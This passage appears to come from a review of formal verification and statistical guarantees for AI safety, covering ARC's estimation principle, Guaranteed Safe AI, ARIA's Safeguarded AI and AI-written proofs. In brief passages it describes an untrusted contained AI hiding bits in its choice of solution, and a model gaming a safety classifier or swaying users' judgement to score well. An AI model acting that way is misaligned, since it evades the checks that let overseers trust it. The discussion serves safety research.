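Such an average also limits the error on most individual networks. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, so if the root-mean-square error is ε, at least 99% have an error of at most 10ε. Sampling gives a similar guarantee, but its uncertainty comes from the random choice of inputs, and more runs on the same network can reduce it. Here the uncertainty comes from the random choice of weights, so running the same estimator again on the same network gives the same answer and doesn't reveal whether that network is one of the exceptions.

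The guarantee weakens when someone chooses the network after seeing how it performs. If a developer generates 20 random networks and keeps the one with the lowest estimated failure rate, the upper bound on the chance that the chosen network is an exception rises from 1% to 20%. With 100 networks, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. Training selects weights far more strongly than this, so a theorem about random weights doesn't cover the trained network.

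ARC therefore proposes a version of the matching sampling principle that includes the training process. Let T(s) be the weights that training produces from a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. A second program observes the training and writes an explanation π(s), using at most a constant factor more time than the training itself. The estimator G then has to satisfy

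E[(G(T(s), π(s), c, ε) − μ(s, c))²] ≤ ε² · E[v(s, c)],

where μ(s, c) and v(s, c) are the mean and variance of the trained network's output in context c. Both averages are over random seeds and contexts. If the explanation takes as long to find as the weights, the developer pays for the equivalent of two training runs.

In this version, the estimator doesn't have to check the explanation. ARC gives the example of a training program that tries many random networks until it finds one with an unusually high average output. The observing program can record this, but there may be no short way to demonstrate it to someone who sees only the final weights. The estimator has to rely on the record, and the theorem would guarantee that this works on average.

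A checkable explanation would require much more computing. In one variant of the principle, ARC multiplies the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters to make up for the selection. For example, among 2ᵇ networks that behave like unrelated random functions, the largest squared deviation is about 1.4b times the typical one, so an estimator needs roughly b times as many runs to reduce its error to the same level. For a network with a billion parameters, the extra factor would be at least a billion, which is more computing than ARC expects anyone to have.

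A proof of the version with training would cover a developer who trains once, with a randomly chosen seed, and keeps an honest record, but it would not automatically cover one who restarts training until the estimated risk looks acceptable. To keep the guarantee, that developer would have to treat all restarts as one training process and give the observing program a record of every attempt.

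## What could such guarantees establish about a large AI system?

A guarantee about a network covers its outputs, but users usually care about the consequences of those outputs. For example, a verifier can prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, the pilots and the weather. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend formal guarantees to these consequences.

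### A model of the world

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must show that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. For a self-driving car, the world model would include other road users, the weather and the car's own components, and the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules.

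Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. They consider a guarantee strong at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search method has a known limit on how much it has left uncovered. ARC's heuristic estimates do not reach that level for trained networks because nobody can bound the estimates' errors.

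The world model can be wrong, which weakens any proof that relies on it. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

To keep this above 99% over a million steps, ε has to be about 10⁻⁸ or less. By the 3/N rule, confirming such a low error rate by observation would take about 300 million steps without an error. The proof therefore moves the need for testing from the AI system to the world model. This can still save work, because developers can reuse one world model for many versions of a system, but not if a new version's actions lead to situations in which nobody has tested the world model.

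People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Like the relaxations verifiers use inside a network, this set can become too loose. If the world model used to verify a chatbot allows readers to do anything with an answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the verifier can prove nothing useful.

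### What a proof leaves out

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that its advocates promise too much. It objects that even a small language model is far too large for existing verifiers, and that the three-part proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into listing specific threats and working out why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

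Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show that verifying software does not guarantee a physical outcome. Engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they proved nothing about whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If the other causes stayed the same, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

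Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have accurate enough models of the most worrying threats. Proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on a human body. A body contains about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

The specification is a problem even with a perfect world model. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A developer could substitute an easier measure that usually tracks harm, but a system that optimises against it may find cases where the measure does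 not match actual harm.

A proof also has to describe the system that is running. Dickson points out that a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check whether the company's servers run the model in the proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the match between the verified model and the real system as a criterion for judging formal evidence. The rounding differences that Szász and colleagues exploited are a small example of such a mismatch.

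### Smaller claims

Proponents reply that many useful claims are much narrower. A commenter on Dickson's essay notes that Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of prohibited sequences without simulating a human body. It would not block a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

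A specification for a whole system can also be simpler than one for its neural network. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anything" is easier to state. Suppose a car never exceeds 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It then stops within

20 · 0.5 + 20²/(2 · 5) = 50 metres.

A proof can show that a car will stop before it hits a stationary object if a backup controller brakes when the radar detects the object 50 metres ahead. The proof doesn't depend on the network that normally drives the car, so the network's size and incidental interactions don't matter. But it assumes that the road has enough grip. On ice, where the car might slow down by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 210 metres to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that check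 during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the proposals that Dickson criticises, compares this approach to bridge building in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers have written rules that produce reliable bridges. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI. Another commenter objects that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails.

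Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules would not withstand such a designer. The alternative is to prove that a system is safe against every action available to a specified class of adversaries, and to design systems so that these proofs stay manageable. This approach makes the most sense for software and hardware that people build from scratch, and is much harder to apply to a network whose structure comes from training.

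Verified software could also replace some networks. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using powerful networks to write programs with proofs that they are correct, then deploying the programs instead of the networks. In Tegmark's tests, AI systems succeeded at writing such programs and proofs in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

AI systems have since verified existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross, who led the study of compact proofs, took part. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines. They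 show that the programs don't crash or misuse memory on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated tests had missed.

The researchers converted existing tests into specifications for these proofs. "Never crash" is easy to specify because it applies to almost any program. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. For example, a messaging program could show one user's messages to another without crashing. To rule this out, someone has to specify which users may read which messages.

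### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to demonstrate useful AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

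ARIA has changed the plan considerably. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because general-purpose models were acquiring the necessary abilities. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also cancelled the second phase of its work on AI that controls physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, says that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

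Most results are still to come. Researchers on one early project interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with Dalrymple, mentions an early version of Kolm, a proof database designed to work with Lean. Dalrymple expected usable tools by the end of 2027, when the programme ends.

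These tools could verify software that a large AI system produces, but they would not prove that the system itself is safe. Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. In this proposal, the AI works in isolation and produces software, possibly including small neural networks that each do one job. Only products with a valid proof leave containment.

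A specification for such a product has to leave the AI little freedom. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, an untrusted AI can hide 10 bits of information in its choice among them. Dalrymple suggests adding tiebreakers until only one solution remains. He estimates that problems of this kind could eventually account for 5–12% of GDP. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to still outperform explicit software at many tasks, so people will have to manage its risks there. A contained tool can also become an agent if a user repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers.

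For small networks that control physical systems, Ammann favours certificates that are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Suppose x measures how far a system is from its target, and a verifier proves that each step reduces the size of x by at least 10% from any starting point between −1 and 1. After n steps, the size of x is then at most 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.01 after 44 steps. The verifier has to analyse the controller for only one step, so its errors don't accumulate over time as they do across layers. A quantity that always shrinks is hard to find in a realistic system, and Ammann proposes training a network to find one.

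### An average needs a specification too

ARC's approach still requires a precise question, even though it does not require a proof. To estimate how often a model fails, an analyst needs a probability distribution D over inputs and a test C that a computer can apply to each output. D partly serves as a world model, and C serves as a safety specification.

C may be another neural network, which is easier to produce than a formal definition of harm. But C's mistakes make the estimate less informative. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a billion uses, and C detects every one of these but also raises a false alarm once in a million uses. Even a perfect estimator would then put the failure rate at about one in a million, and 99.9% of that would be false alarms. A developer could train the model to avoid those false alarms and reduce the estimate a thousandfold without preventing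 any catastrophes. If C missed some catastrophes, the estimate would leave them out.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow formal specifications to include neural networks for concepts that people can't define by hand. A worst-case proof would then have to hold even for adversarial examples that this part of the specification gets wrong, and on those inputs it would prove the wrong thing. Such inputs affect an average-case estimate less if they are rare under D, but training the model against C could make them common.

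Michael Winer of ARC described both gaps in June 2026. The distribution of real inputs has to come from data, because no analysis of a model's weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help. Since any set of examples is finite, the analyst also needs assumptions about what kind of distribution produced them. ARC trusts such examples because training has not shaped the inputs to look safe, but this reason is weaker for inputs from attackers or other AI systems.

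The other gap is what Winer calls "something to align to". ARC needs a mathematically defined function, even if it is very slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. Since nobody has found a short set of rules that captures morality, Winer considers having the AI rely partly on what its user would conclude later. But an AI could then get a high score by influencing the user's judgement instead of improving the user's situation. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

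If the function scores states of the world, ARC also needs an account of how outputs change the world. ARC then faces the question critics ask about guaranteed safe AI.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems have made proofs much easier to find, as the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and the 180 million lines of proof about open-source software show. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but doubted it would help enough with models and specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification and modelling have indeed become the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic employee had Claude describe a piece of software in formal languages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a good way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the software is correct.

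AI could also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise proposed specifications and to find cases where two of them conflict. People would still have to decide which version they want. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools that help people inspect them.

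For large networks, whether a short enough proof exists matters as much as how hard it is to find one. The software proofs have about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At 33 lines per weight, a proof about the smallest GPT-2 would have about 4 billion lines. AI systems might be able to write a proof that long, so a proof whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights is not the main worry.

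Software proofs can stay this short because programmers usually have a reason why their code works. For example, a loop might check before each step that it has not reached the end of the input. One short argument about that check covers every possible input, although there are 2⁵³⁶⁸⁷⁰⁹¹² inputs of exactly 64 megabytes. Training can produce a network that works without any such reason. If nothing simpler explains why 400 small contributions never line up, a proof has to work through the combinations, and a better prover cannot skip them. When each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases, a verifier that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more ReLUs in the same time.

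Better provers can help where a short proof exists but nobody has found it. Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies by hand for very small networks. AI systems could search for similar strategies in many more networks and use much more complicated explanations than a person could follow. This would test whether we lack proofs about larger networks because none exist or because too few people have looked.

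AI could also prove that verifiers are free of bugs. A machine-checked proof of a verifier's soundness would settle cases like the 200 unconfirmed proofs for small vision transformers in the 2026 competition. A verifier that outputs proofs for a small trusted program to check would also settle them. According to Tegmark, a proof checker is about 300 lines of Python.

AI systems might also help improve average-case methods. An AI system found the counterexample to ARC's conjecture about cumulative error, and one might similarly extend the error bound of Wu and colleagues from polynomial activation functions to ReLUs. A similar theorem for trained networks would first need a precise statement of what information about training the estimator is given, and ARC has not yet found the right form for that information.
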